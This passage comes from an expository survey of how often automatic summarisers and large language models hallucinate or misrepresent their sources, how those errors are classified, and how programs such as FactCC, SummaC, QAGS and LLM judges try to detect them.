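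| Average share of "faithful" votes | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 70% | 40% |
| Summariser based on BERT | 95% | 61% |

The full difference is probably larger, because the pointer-generator copied about 70% of its CNN and *Daily Mail* sentences in one of these two ways. If all the copied sentences were faithful, only about 9% of its sentences on that collection were unfaithful, compared with about 60% on the BBC articles, where it could not copy this way. The reliability of the same design depended heavily on how much rewriting its training examples called for.

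A summary with several sentences has more chances to contain an error than a summary with one, so on length alone the single-sentence BBC summaries should have had the lower rate. Maynez and colleagues expected the problem of hallucination in single sentences to extend to longer summaries, which they considered harder to write. Hallucination was also a problem in the longer summaries, but copying kept their rate down.

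The average error count for abstractive systems also depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, counted errors in ten systems' summaries of the same 150 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. An ordinary neural summariser with no mechanism for copying words from the source misrepresented it 304 times. The pointer-generator did so 14 times, and BART, a pretrained network from Facebook, twice.

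### How the counting rule changes the rate

Even the same annotations can produce different rates. In *TRUE* (2022), researchers at Google and elsewhere recounted Maynez and colleagues' 2,500 summaries by majority vote, so that a summary failed if at least two of its three annotators found any hallucination in it. By this count 10.2% passed, compared with about 23% under the original rule, which counted a summary as faithful even if all three annotators objected to it, as long as they had not marked a word in common. The strictest rule fails a summary if any annotator objects. Maynez and colleagues seem to have used it to select summaries for their test of truth, which covered 1,869 of the systems' 2,000 summaries, or 93%.

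Researchers also disagreed about what counts as an error. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) relabelled six sets of human judgements so that each summary was either consistent with its source or not. In the four sets that covered only CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the share of consistent summaries ranged from 6.6% to 90.6%. The lowest figure came from Huang and colleagues' annotations, because *SummaC* counted a summary as inconsistent if it left out a key point or included something unimportant. In that set, BART misrepresented its source only twice but omitted key points 115 times. The highest figure came from a set that included extractive systems.

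The measured error rate also depends on what counts as the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* reported that the BBC reference summaries often contained details, such as first names, that were missing from the rest of the article, which made it hard for people to tell when a system had made a mistake. For that study, people therefore judged the summaries against the article with the journalist's sentence put back at the top. They found 48.5% of BART's BBC summaries consistent, according to the count in *TRUE*. That is about twice the faithful share in Maynez and colleagues' study, but BART was also a stronger system, so the restored sentence can't account for all of the difference.

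The annotators also made mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several large language models relabel 160 of Maynez and colleagues' summaries. Two of the researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed with the original majority-vote label, and concluded that 27 of the 160 original labels (16.9%) were wrong.

The 27 labelling mistakes do not overturn the main finding. Only 17 of the 160 summaries were originally labelled consistent. Even if all 27 mistakes were faithful summaries labelled as unfaithful, only 44 summaries, or 27.5%, would be consistent. Nearly three quarters would still contain a hallucination, which is close to the original study's figure. The recheck could have missed errors in the labels that the models accepted, but there would have to be many of them to change the finding.

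### "Virtually useless in practice"

In late 2019, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues wrote that "up to 30%" of abstractive summaries contained factual inconsistencies, and that such levels made automatically generated summaries "virtually useless in practice". Their preprint, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, introduced a program for checking summaries. They cited four studies, including Cao and colleagues' count of headlines, the count of 60 errors in 200 summaries, and a study by Tobias Falke and colleagues that put the rate at about 25%.

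"Useless" was a fair description for anyone who needed to rely on a summary without opening the article, but too strong for someone who only wanted to decide which articles to read. If 30% of summaries contained an error, with nothing to show which ones, checking them all would use up much of the time they were meant to save.

Within months, Maynez and colleagues reported rates above 70%, which showed that "up to 30%" was wrong as an upper limit. But Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) kept both statements in the published version of their paper, even though they had added a test of their program on Maynez and colleagues' annotations. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a survey that cites Maynez and colleagues, also repeated the 30% figure.

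All these rates describe networks from about 2015 to 2020 that learned to summarise from a single news collection, and they do not show how often the large language models of 2026 make mistakes.

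## Sorting the errors into kinds, 2020 to 2026

An error rate counts a wrong date the same as a reversed vote result. Dividing hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic helps only a little, because a swapped name, a wrong date and a false causal claim all count as intrinsic. Engineers repairing a system and editors checking its output need to know which of these errors it makes.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, proposed seven classes of error. They pointed out that people often disagree about whether a whole summary is factual, and that a yes-or-no label doesn't show how many errors the summary contains or how serious they are.

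### The seven classes of FRANK

The classes come from linguistics. A sentence usually has a predicate (what happens), main participants, and circumstances such as time and place, and a program can get any of these wrong. It can also misuse a pronoun or invent a connection between two statements. Two more classes cover statements that nobody can check against the article, because the article lacks the information or the statement makes no sense.

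Suppose the Harwick newspaper prints a second item about the pool:

> Harwick's Mill Lane swimming pool will close on 30 June. In a survey of 212 of its users, 61% said they would swim less often afterwards. The council leader, Tom Birch, said, "I would love to keep it open, but the roof is beyond us." Councillor Ana Reyes called the closure short-sighted and said it might harm the health of some older residents.

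| Class | What is wrong | False summary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The Mill Lane pool will reopen on 30 June." |
| Entity | A main participant, or a description of one | "Tom Birch called the closure short-sighted." |
| Circumstance | The time, place, manner or a similar detail | "The pool will close on 30 July." |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing clear | "Ana Reyes disagreed with Tom Birch. She said the roof was beyond the council." |
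| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects two statements | "The pool will close because most of its users plan to swim less." |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | "Residents have started a petition to save the pool." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The pool roof 30 June closes users beyond." |

"Out-of-article" is a new name for extrinsic hallucination. The classes can overlap, and an annotator could assign more than one to a sentence. The "she" in the fourth example, for instance, also attributes Birch's remark to the wrong person.

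Pagnoni and colleagues tested the scheme on 2,250 summaries, of which 1,250 came from five systems trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 1,000 from four systems trained on BBC articles. Three trained online workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the class of error was only 0.39, even for sentences that all three considered wrong. The classes are therefore better for describing the errors a system tends to make than for deciding what is wrong with one sentence.

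The workers' majority verdict on whether a sentence was factual had an agreement of 0.86 with an expert's on 201 sentences, compared with 0.65 in an earlier study. Pagnoni and colleagues credit the error classes, which make people look for specific faults, but they also trained their workers and tested them continuously, which must have helped.

By this count, 43% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries and 92% of the BBC ones contained an error. Entity and coreference errors were the most common in the longer CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries. In the BBC ones, out-of-article errors were the most common, followed by entity errors. The BBC summaries had no link or coreference errors because each is a single sentence.

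On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 74% of the summaries from a neural network without pretraining had an error, compared with 23% and 27% for two pretrained systems. The pretrained systems made far fewer mistakes about events, participants and circumstances, but bad pronouns and false links made up a larger share of their errors.

Garbled grammar came mostly from the older networks, and some later schemes drop it because current models write fluent English. *InFi-Check* (2026), a project on checking facts in language model output, still uses the predicate, entity and circumstance classes. Unsupported additions also persist. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested three large language models on 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and found that unsupported claims were the main failure of all three.

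### Additions that are true

FRANK counts every addition as an error. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that many additions are useful. In one of their examples, a BBC article about asylum seekers referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, and a reader who did not follow European politics would have needed them. FaithBench, a later collection of annotated summaries, labels such acceptable additions "benign".

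To find out how common such additions are, Cao, Dong and Cheung examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries of BBC articles:

| Item in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Added and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

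About half of the added items were true. Maynez and colleagues had found that hallucinated summaries were rarely true, but they judged whole sentences and tested weaker systems.

The same figures also support the case against additions, because a reader who trusted every added name or date in these summaries would have been wrong about half the time. Even the annotators often had to consult Wikipedia or Google to tell which were true.

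A program might be able to do some of this sorting. Cao, Dong and Cheung compared two probabilities for each item:

- prior = P(item | rest of the summary)
- posterior = P(item | rest of the summary, article)

They expected an article to make a true addition more probable, even if the article never mentions it. An article about a Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament, for example, should raise the probability of "Jean-Claude". If the article barely changes the probability, the item is more likely to be an invention. Their program classified a new item by finding the 20 labelled items with the most similar probabilities, and also considered whether the item appeared in the article. It was right about truth 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for a program that called every item true.

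Adding background to a summary is easiest to justify when the summary is for a particular audience, which may need information that the article's own readers already had. A summariser could answer much of the objection to such additions by labelling them, so that readers know which parts the source does not support.

### Kinds that language models brought forward

FRANK's classes fit a summary that changes a fact. Large language models also produce summaries that keep the facts roughly right but change how far a claim reaches, how certain it is, or who stands behind it. The second Harwick item can illustrate these too:

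| Kind | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Broader claim | "People swim less when their local pool closes." | What 61% of one pool's users expected has become a general rule. |
| Lost hedge | "Ana Reyes said the closure would harm the health of older residents." | "Might" and "some" have gone. |
| Opinion presented as fact | "The short-sighted closure takes effect on 30 June." | Reyes's opinion now has no owner. |
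| Altered quotation | Tom Birch said: "We can't afford a new roof." | The quotation marks enclose words he did not use. |
| Speaker confusion | "Ana Reyes said she would love to keep the pool open." | Birch said this. |
| Omission | "Tom Birch said he would love to keep the pool open." | The second half of his sentence is missing. |

Some of these would fit into FRANK with a little effort, because its circumstance class includes modality, which words such as "might" express. *InFi-Check* instead puts a similar change under predicate errors, in an example where a film business that "should still reach" $9 billion becomes one that "reached" it. Newer schemes often give such changes their own classes. The ten categories for financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) include dropped qualifiers and over-generalisation.

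### Claims broader than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether chatbots exaggerate the reach of scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about a specific group or number of people becomes a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "75%".
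- A result in the past tense ("the treatment reduced pain") moves into the present ("the treatment reduces pain").
- A description of results becomes a recommendation.

In one case, the source concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B omitted the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

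Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these types. The next table gives the number of summaries that contained one, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
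| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model tested both with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. They found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models and the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts.

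People who summarise science overgeneralise too, so the researchers also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 articles for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Experts writing for other experts set a high standard, though, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

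In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures departures from an abstract's wording even when the broader claim is reasonable. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and that scientists routinely generalise further in the discussion sections of their own papers. A summary may have to do the same to help readers make sense of a finding.

The objection partly holds for changes of tense. In one counted case, a summary changed the finding that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats to the claim that it "does not significantly increase" them, and few readers would feel misled. The objection is much weaker for dulaglutide, where a doctor would need the missing details. Peters and Chin-Yee count each as one overgeneralisation, so their rates show how often models drop an author's limits, not how often the result is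 harmful. They say they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They used the original text as the standard, as is also done when judging faithfulness, because the user had asked for a summary of it.

The summaries were collected in 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models. When Grawitch used the same three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the study itself, the broadening did not reliably appear. He presents this as an anecdote because it involved only one article.

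A summary can also err by being more specific than its source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies the label "unsupported specificity" to a summary by the model Kimi that described GPT and Claude as having nearly identical writing styles. The source described similarity within model families in general and did not single out any pair.

### Lost hedges

Dropping "may" from a claim changes how certain it is, but not how broadly it applies. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured such changes by showing a language model two versions of a text, without saying which was the original, and asking which expressed more certainty. When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, the certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases. In a radiology report, chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a paraphrase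 presented it as the definite explanation.

Across the scientific and medical tests, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 did not. When rewriting scientific findings as news, the models changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% for journalists covering the same findings. This comparison is rough because the journalists were not working to the same instructions.

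Belem and colleagues also gave the models 500 whole abstracts, in tests that included summarising. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that they could match between the abstract and the model's output, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for single sentences, because they had not fully checked this version of the measure against human judgement.

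Repeated paraphrasing can make overstated certainty more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five, each based on the last. A summary of a summary may therefore sound more certain than either author intended.

### Opinions, quotations and speakers

Conversations are harder to summarise than articles in one respect, because the program has to turn "I" and "you" into a third-person account and keep track of who said what. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, drew up ten classes of error for this task. Five concern speakers and their turns:

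- turns in the wrong order
- a missing turn
- words attributed to the wrong speaker
- an assumption about a speaker's identity, such as their gender
- a speaker's claim presented as fact

The other five concern the content of a turn:

- details linked wrongly, such as roast potatoes and beet salad in place of roast beets and potato salad
- a changed meaning, which includes exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements
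- words that nobody said
- an explanation from outside the conversation
- a missing detail

The researchers applied the classes to summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries, and most types appeared in 15% to 30% of them. No summary contained an assumption about a speaker's identity, probably because the speakers were labeled only "Human" and "Assistant".

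A speaker's claim appeared as fact in 20.8% of the summaries. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it "began looking up a recipe", though the conversation shows only that the assistant said so. Ramnath and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because it is often harmless in casual conversation. The difference between a claim and a fact matters more in a summary of a call between a bank and a client, where either may be wrong or lying.

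The same problem arises in news, where an opinion appears to be the publication's own if the summary omits who holds it. Broadcasters who test AI assistants look for this fault and for altered quotations. A test that checks only meaning can miss an altered quotation. "We can't afford a new roof" is a fair paraphrase of what Birch said, but the quotation marks falsely present it as his exact words.

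### Whether an omission is a hallucination

An omission is not a hallucination, because it is not in the summary, and every summary leaves things out on purpose. Ramnath and colleagues call incompleteness a grey area, because what a summary has to include depends on who will use it. 73.4% of the summaries failed their strictest test, which counts any missing detail, and 29.7% failed when each turn needed only some mention.

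The boundary between omission and hallucination is less clear than the definition suggests. When a summary drops "might" from Reyes's remark, the source no longer supports the sentence, so the omission has produced a hallucination. When it stops after "Tom Birch said he would love to keep the pool open", the sentence is true and faithful, but a reader may conclude that the pool will stay open. Such an omission can mislead as much as an invention, and a check that only tests whether the source supports each sentence will miss it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the general problem that a fully supported summary can lack the decision, condition or quantity that gives the source its meaning.

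*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes a real error by a system that answers questions about research papers. Asked about the difficulties of modelling a large number of data types, the system discussed computing efficiency but missed the source paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Because that growth caused all the other difficulties, the system's answer was misleading without it.

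In medicine, omissions may be more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. The gap was smaller in another evaluation it cites, of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, where 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

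Lin and colleagues also built a program that learns from doctors' past summaries which facts they tend to include, then lists those missing from a new summary. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the program's top ten candidates for each stay, and on average 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as important omissions by at least one clinician.

### What a reader can notice

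A reader who has only the summary can notice garbled grammar, an unclear pronoun, or a claim that contradicts common knowledge. Almost all other errors, such as a wrong date, a swapped speaker or an altered quotation, look normal. The false petition in Harwick reads as smoothly as the true closing date. Knowing the subject helps readers catch errors about names and well-known events, but it helps less with new information, which is usually why they are reading the summary.

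A reader who has the source can quickly check names, dates, numbers and quotations by searching for them. False links between claims take longer to check, because the claims themselves can have a basis in the source. In "The pool will close because most of its users plan to swim less", for example, both halves have a basis in the article and only the "because" is wrong.

Lost hedges and broadened claims are even harder to spot, because most of the summary's words match the source. Belem and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of texts side by side and asked which was more certain. Agreement was weak, at about 0.25. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Uwe Peters said that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until one notices that it has changed the meaning.

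Broad claims may be especially likely to mislead readers without scientific training. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales. Compared with psychologists and biomedical researchers, laypeople thought that generics such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applied to more people (by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively) and were slightly more credible. The study did not test whether anyone could spot an overgeneralised summary, but it suggests that laypeople would interpret one more broadly than specialists would.

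Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, because the summary contains nothing to check. To find one, a reader has to read the whole source and decide what mattered, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

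## Programs that check summaries, 2019 to 2026

Checking a summary by hand can take as long as reading the source, so from 2019 researchers developed programs to do the checking. Such a program takes the source and the summary and produces a score or a label such as "consistent" or "inconsistent". Unlike ROUGE, it needs no reference summary. Engineers can use it to compare summarisers or to choose between drafts, and a publisher could use it to hold back doubtful summaries.

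Most of these programs rely on entailment, on question answering, or on a large language model that acts as a judge.

### Choosing between drafts by entailment

An entailment program is trained on labelled pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A source should entail everything in a faithful summary, so these programs seemed well suited to checking summaries.

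Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested the idea on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. They first counted errors in 100 summaries from each of three systems, with nine online workers checking every summary. The pointer-generator made errors in 8% of its summaries. Two newer systems, which reworded more, made errors in 26% and 25%, although their ROUGE scores were higher. In one summary, Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", when the article was describing the duchess.

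They then tried to reduce the errors in four steps:

1. The summariser writes several drafts for each article.
2. The entailment program compares each sentence of a draft with every sentence of the article and keeps the highest probability, since one supporting sentence is enough.
3. The average of these probabilities is the draft's score.
4. The draft with the highest score becomes the summary.

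For a draft with n sentences, the score is:

score = (1 ÷ n) × sum over the draft's sentences of [highest P(article sentence entails draft sentence)]

In a trial on 107 articles, each with five drafts that included at least one correct and one incorrect summary, the summariser ranked an incorrect draft first for 42.1% of articles. Choosing the draft with an entailment program built on BERT cut this to 28.0%. Two other programs reduced the error rate slightly, and two increased it. The BERT version was not available for the final test, so the researchers used one of the programs that had helped slightly. It chose among 100 drafts per article, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because it replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones but 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. A difference that small could be chance, but the method did not produce the improvement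 the researchers wanted.

In one example, an article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. A draft summary wrongly stated that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five entailment programs gave at least a 96% probability that this sentence followed from the article. Every word of it appears in the article, and Falke and colleagues suspected that the programs relied too much on shared words and that the training pairs were too unlike news.

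### Training on deliberate mistakes

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues wanted a program trained on the kinds of mistakes that summarisers make. Nobody had a large enough collection of labelled mistakes, so they manufactured one. They took sentences from news articles and altered them automatically. Applied to the first Harwick item, their method would give results like these:

| Alteration | Result | Label |
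|---|---|---|
| Translate into another language and back | "On Tuesday the council decided to shut the pool." | Consistent |
| Add or remove "not" | "The town could afford the repairs." | Inconsistent |
| Swap a name for another in the article | "Ana Reyes said the town could not afford the repairs." | Inconsistent |
| Swap a number for another in the article | "The nearest other pool was 2 miles away." | Inconsistent |

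FactCC was a version of BERT trained to label a single summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the whole article. It was trained on just over a million examples, about half of them inconsistent. The methods used to create them included swapping pronouns, as well as repeating or deleting words at random so that the program would learn to tolerate clumsy writing.

They tested it on 503 sentences from real summarisers, which they had labelled themselves. About 85% of the sentences in their labelled collection were consistent, so a program that passed everything would be right about 85% of the time without catching a single error. Researchers therefore usually report balanced accuracy:

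balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries passed + share of unfaithful summaries flagged)

FactCC scored 74% on a test where a program that guesses or passes everything would score 50%. The same network scored 52% when trained on ordinary entailment pairs.

A second version also highlighted the suspect words and the relevant passage of the article. With these highlights, people checked a sentence in 178 seconds on average instead of 225. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

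FactCC was good mainly at finding mistakes like the ones in its training data. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues reported that most of its errors involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate artificially. It also checked one sentence at a time, so it could not detect a pronoun that referred to the wrong person in the previous sentence of the summary. Its accuracy fell sharply on other researchers' collections. Laban and colleagues measured 58% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and 59% on FRANK.

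### A score for every pair of sentences

Laban and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch between whole articles and programs trained on single sentences. Their own program, SummaC, divides both texts into sentences and computes an entailment probability for every pair. In their main example, the article has four sentences and the summary has three:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
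|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The scores in the bottom row average 0.67, and the unsupported sentence is the one that scored 0.04. When the researchers gave an entailment program the full article and the full summary, it estimated a 0.91 probability that the article entailed the summary.

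This is the same calculation that Falke and colleagues had used, so the division into sentences can't explain why SummaC did better. Much of the gain came from stronger entailment programs. Across six collections of labelled summaries, the calculation reached a balanced accuracy of 57% with an older design that Falke and colleagues had tested, and 72% with a newer one. For a program trained on ordinary sentence pairs, dividing the texts raised the score from 56% to 70%. It made no difference to the best program, which had also trained on a collection made for fact-checking.

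A second version of SummaC uses all the numbers in a column instead of only the highest. It sorts them into 50 ranges and applies weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This version scored 74.4%, the best result at the time. It could process more than 400 articles a minute, while programs based on question answering processed 20 to 40.

SummaC can wrongly flag a sentence that combines facts from different parts of the source. "The council will close a pool that needs £400,000 of roof repairs" is faithful to the Harwick item, but no single sentence of the item entails it. Averaging the sentence scores can also hide an error. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the summary still scores 0.89.

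Researchers still used entailment programs in 2026. Williams used a small one to score the 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, comparing each sentence with the whole trial record. The faithfulness score was the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. When Laban and colleagues compared whole articles with single summary sentences, a program trained on ordinary pairs scored only 57%. Some of the unsupported claims that Williams reported may therefore be false alarms.

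### Asking questions about the summary

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* introduced a program called QAGS that applies this idea:

1. One network picks out names and other noun phrases in the summary and writes questions that they would answer. QAGS keeps 20 of these questions.
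2. Another network answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
3. QAGS compares the two answers by the words they share, using the same F1 formula as ROUGE-1, and averages the results.

In one example, the article described a knife attack in London in which a member of the public sprayed the attacker with a fire extinguisher. The summary changed the attacker's first name, moved the attack to a university building and gave him the extinguisher:

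| Question | Answer from article | Answer from summary | F1, ignoring "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

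The average is 0.375, and an editor can use the questions to see where to look. But the wrong name gets half marks because the surname matches. Correct answers can also score zero. In a summary about mummified birds, "ancient Egypt" and "six separate catacombs" were both correct answers to where the birds had been found, but they scored zero because they share no words.

On CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best score based on shared words. On BBC summaries the correlation was only 0.17, against 0.13 for ROUGE-1. The researchers examined 400 of the questions from the BBC summaries to find out why. Nearly 9% of the questions made no sense. The network answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article, but almost none wrongly from the summary. The main weakness of QAGS was therefore that it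 often failed to find the right answer in a long text.

Durmus and colleagues built a similar program, FEQA, which answers each question using only the article. It then compares the answer with the phrase in the summary that prompted the question. One of their examples is a summary in which the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth. If the question were when she died, a correct answer from the article would not match the date in the summary.

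Durmus and colleagues reported that FEQA was the only automatic score they tried that correlated with human judgements on BBC summaries. Maynez and colleagues, using a different question-answering program, had found almost no correlation. In a later comparison by Laban and colleagues, FEQA's balanced accuracy was 59%, while a newer program that drew questions from both the article and its summary scored 69%. Results for these programs depend heavily on how well the two networks that write and answer the questions work.

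### Old errors and newer ones

While researchers improved the checkers, the summarisers were changing too. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, asked whether checkers that caught the errors of old systems could also catch those of newer ones. They combined nine collections of labelled summaries and grouped them by the type of system that had written them. The old group included the pointer-generator, and the newest consisted of BART and two other pretrained networks, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the nine checkers:

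| Checker | CNN and *Daily Mail*, old systems | CNN and *Daily Mail*, newest | BBC, old systems | BBC, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, second version | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |

On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, all nine checkers did worse on summaries from the newest systems, by 1.5 to 23 percentage points. Tang and colleagues explain that old systems made obvious errors, such as repetition, while the newer ones made subtler ones. On BBC articles, accuracy did not drop consistently, but most checkers were not very accurate on any group of systems.

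About 70% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries in the test came from the old systems. A checker could therefore get a good overall score mostly by catching errors that newer summarisers no longer made. When the researchers used only summaries from the newest group of systems and allowed each checker a single cut-off score, the second version of SummaC fell to 61% on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries. An older question-answering program, which SummaC had beaten in Laban and colleagues' comparison, scored 70%.

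ChatGPT's results depended on the wording of the prompt. With one prompt that asked it to reason step by step, it scored 49.7% on the newest CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, no better than guessing.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a source and its summary and instructed to report whether the source supports the summary. It needs no special training.

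Some judges first split the text into separate claims. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) labels each claim as supported or unsupported, then computes:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The sentence "The council voted 7 to 2 to repair the pool, which opened in 1968" contains three claims: the vote count, the decision and the date. Only the decision is wrong, so the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. *HalluScan* instructs the judge to use general knowledge as well as the source. The judge might therefore count a true claim as supported even if it isn't in the source, which suits a test of factuality better than a test of faithfulness.

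A classifier trained for this one task is a smaller and cheaper alternative. The AI company Vectara released the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) in 2023 and uses it to rank language models on a public leaderboard. HHEM classifies a summary of a passage as consistent or hallucinated. The open version has 110 million parameters. Its training data includes human-labelled summaries written by large language models, but Vectara keeps most of the details confidential.

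*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers and judges on four collections of labelled summaries. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to base its answer on.) Several of the researchers worked at Vectara. HHEM's balanced accuracy averaged 66% on whole summaries. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 77%. A classifier with 7 billion parameters reached 74%, ahead of several of the judges. Splitting summaries into claims did not reliably help. It raised HHEM's average by about one point, but GPT-4o did better on whole summaries.

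### FaithBench, a collection of hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) was much harder than the other three collections. It contains summaries by ten large language models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. To avoid spending experts' time on obvious errors, the researchers looked for summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed those with garbled text, leaving 66 passages and 660 summaries.

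Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every doubtful stretch of words and gave it one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage or adds something unsupported and untrue.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, because general knowledge or reasoning supports it.
- **Questionable:** a case where the answer depends on whom one asks.

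Each summary took the worst label given to any part of it. Agreement between annotators reached 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels only after discussion, and it was low for the other two labels. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, so experts also miss these errors.

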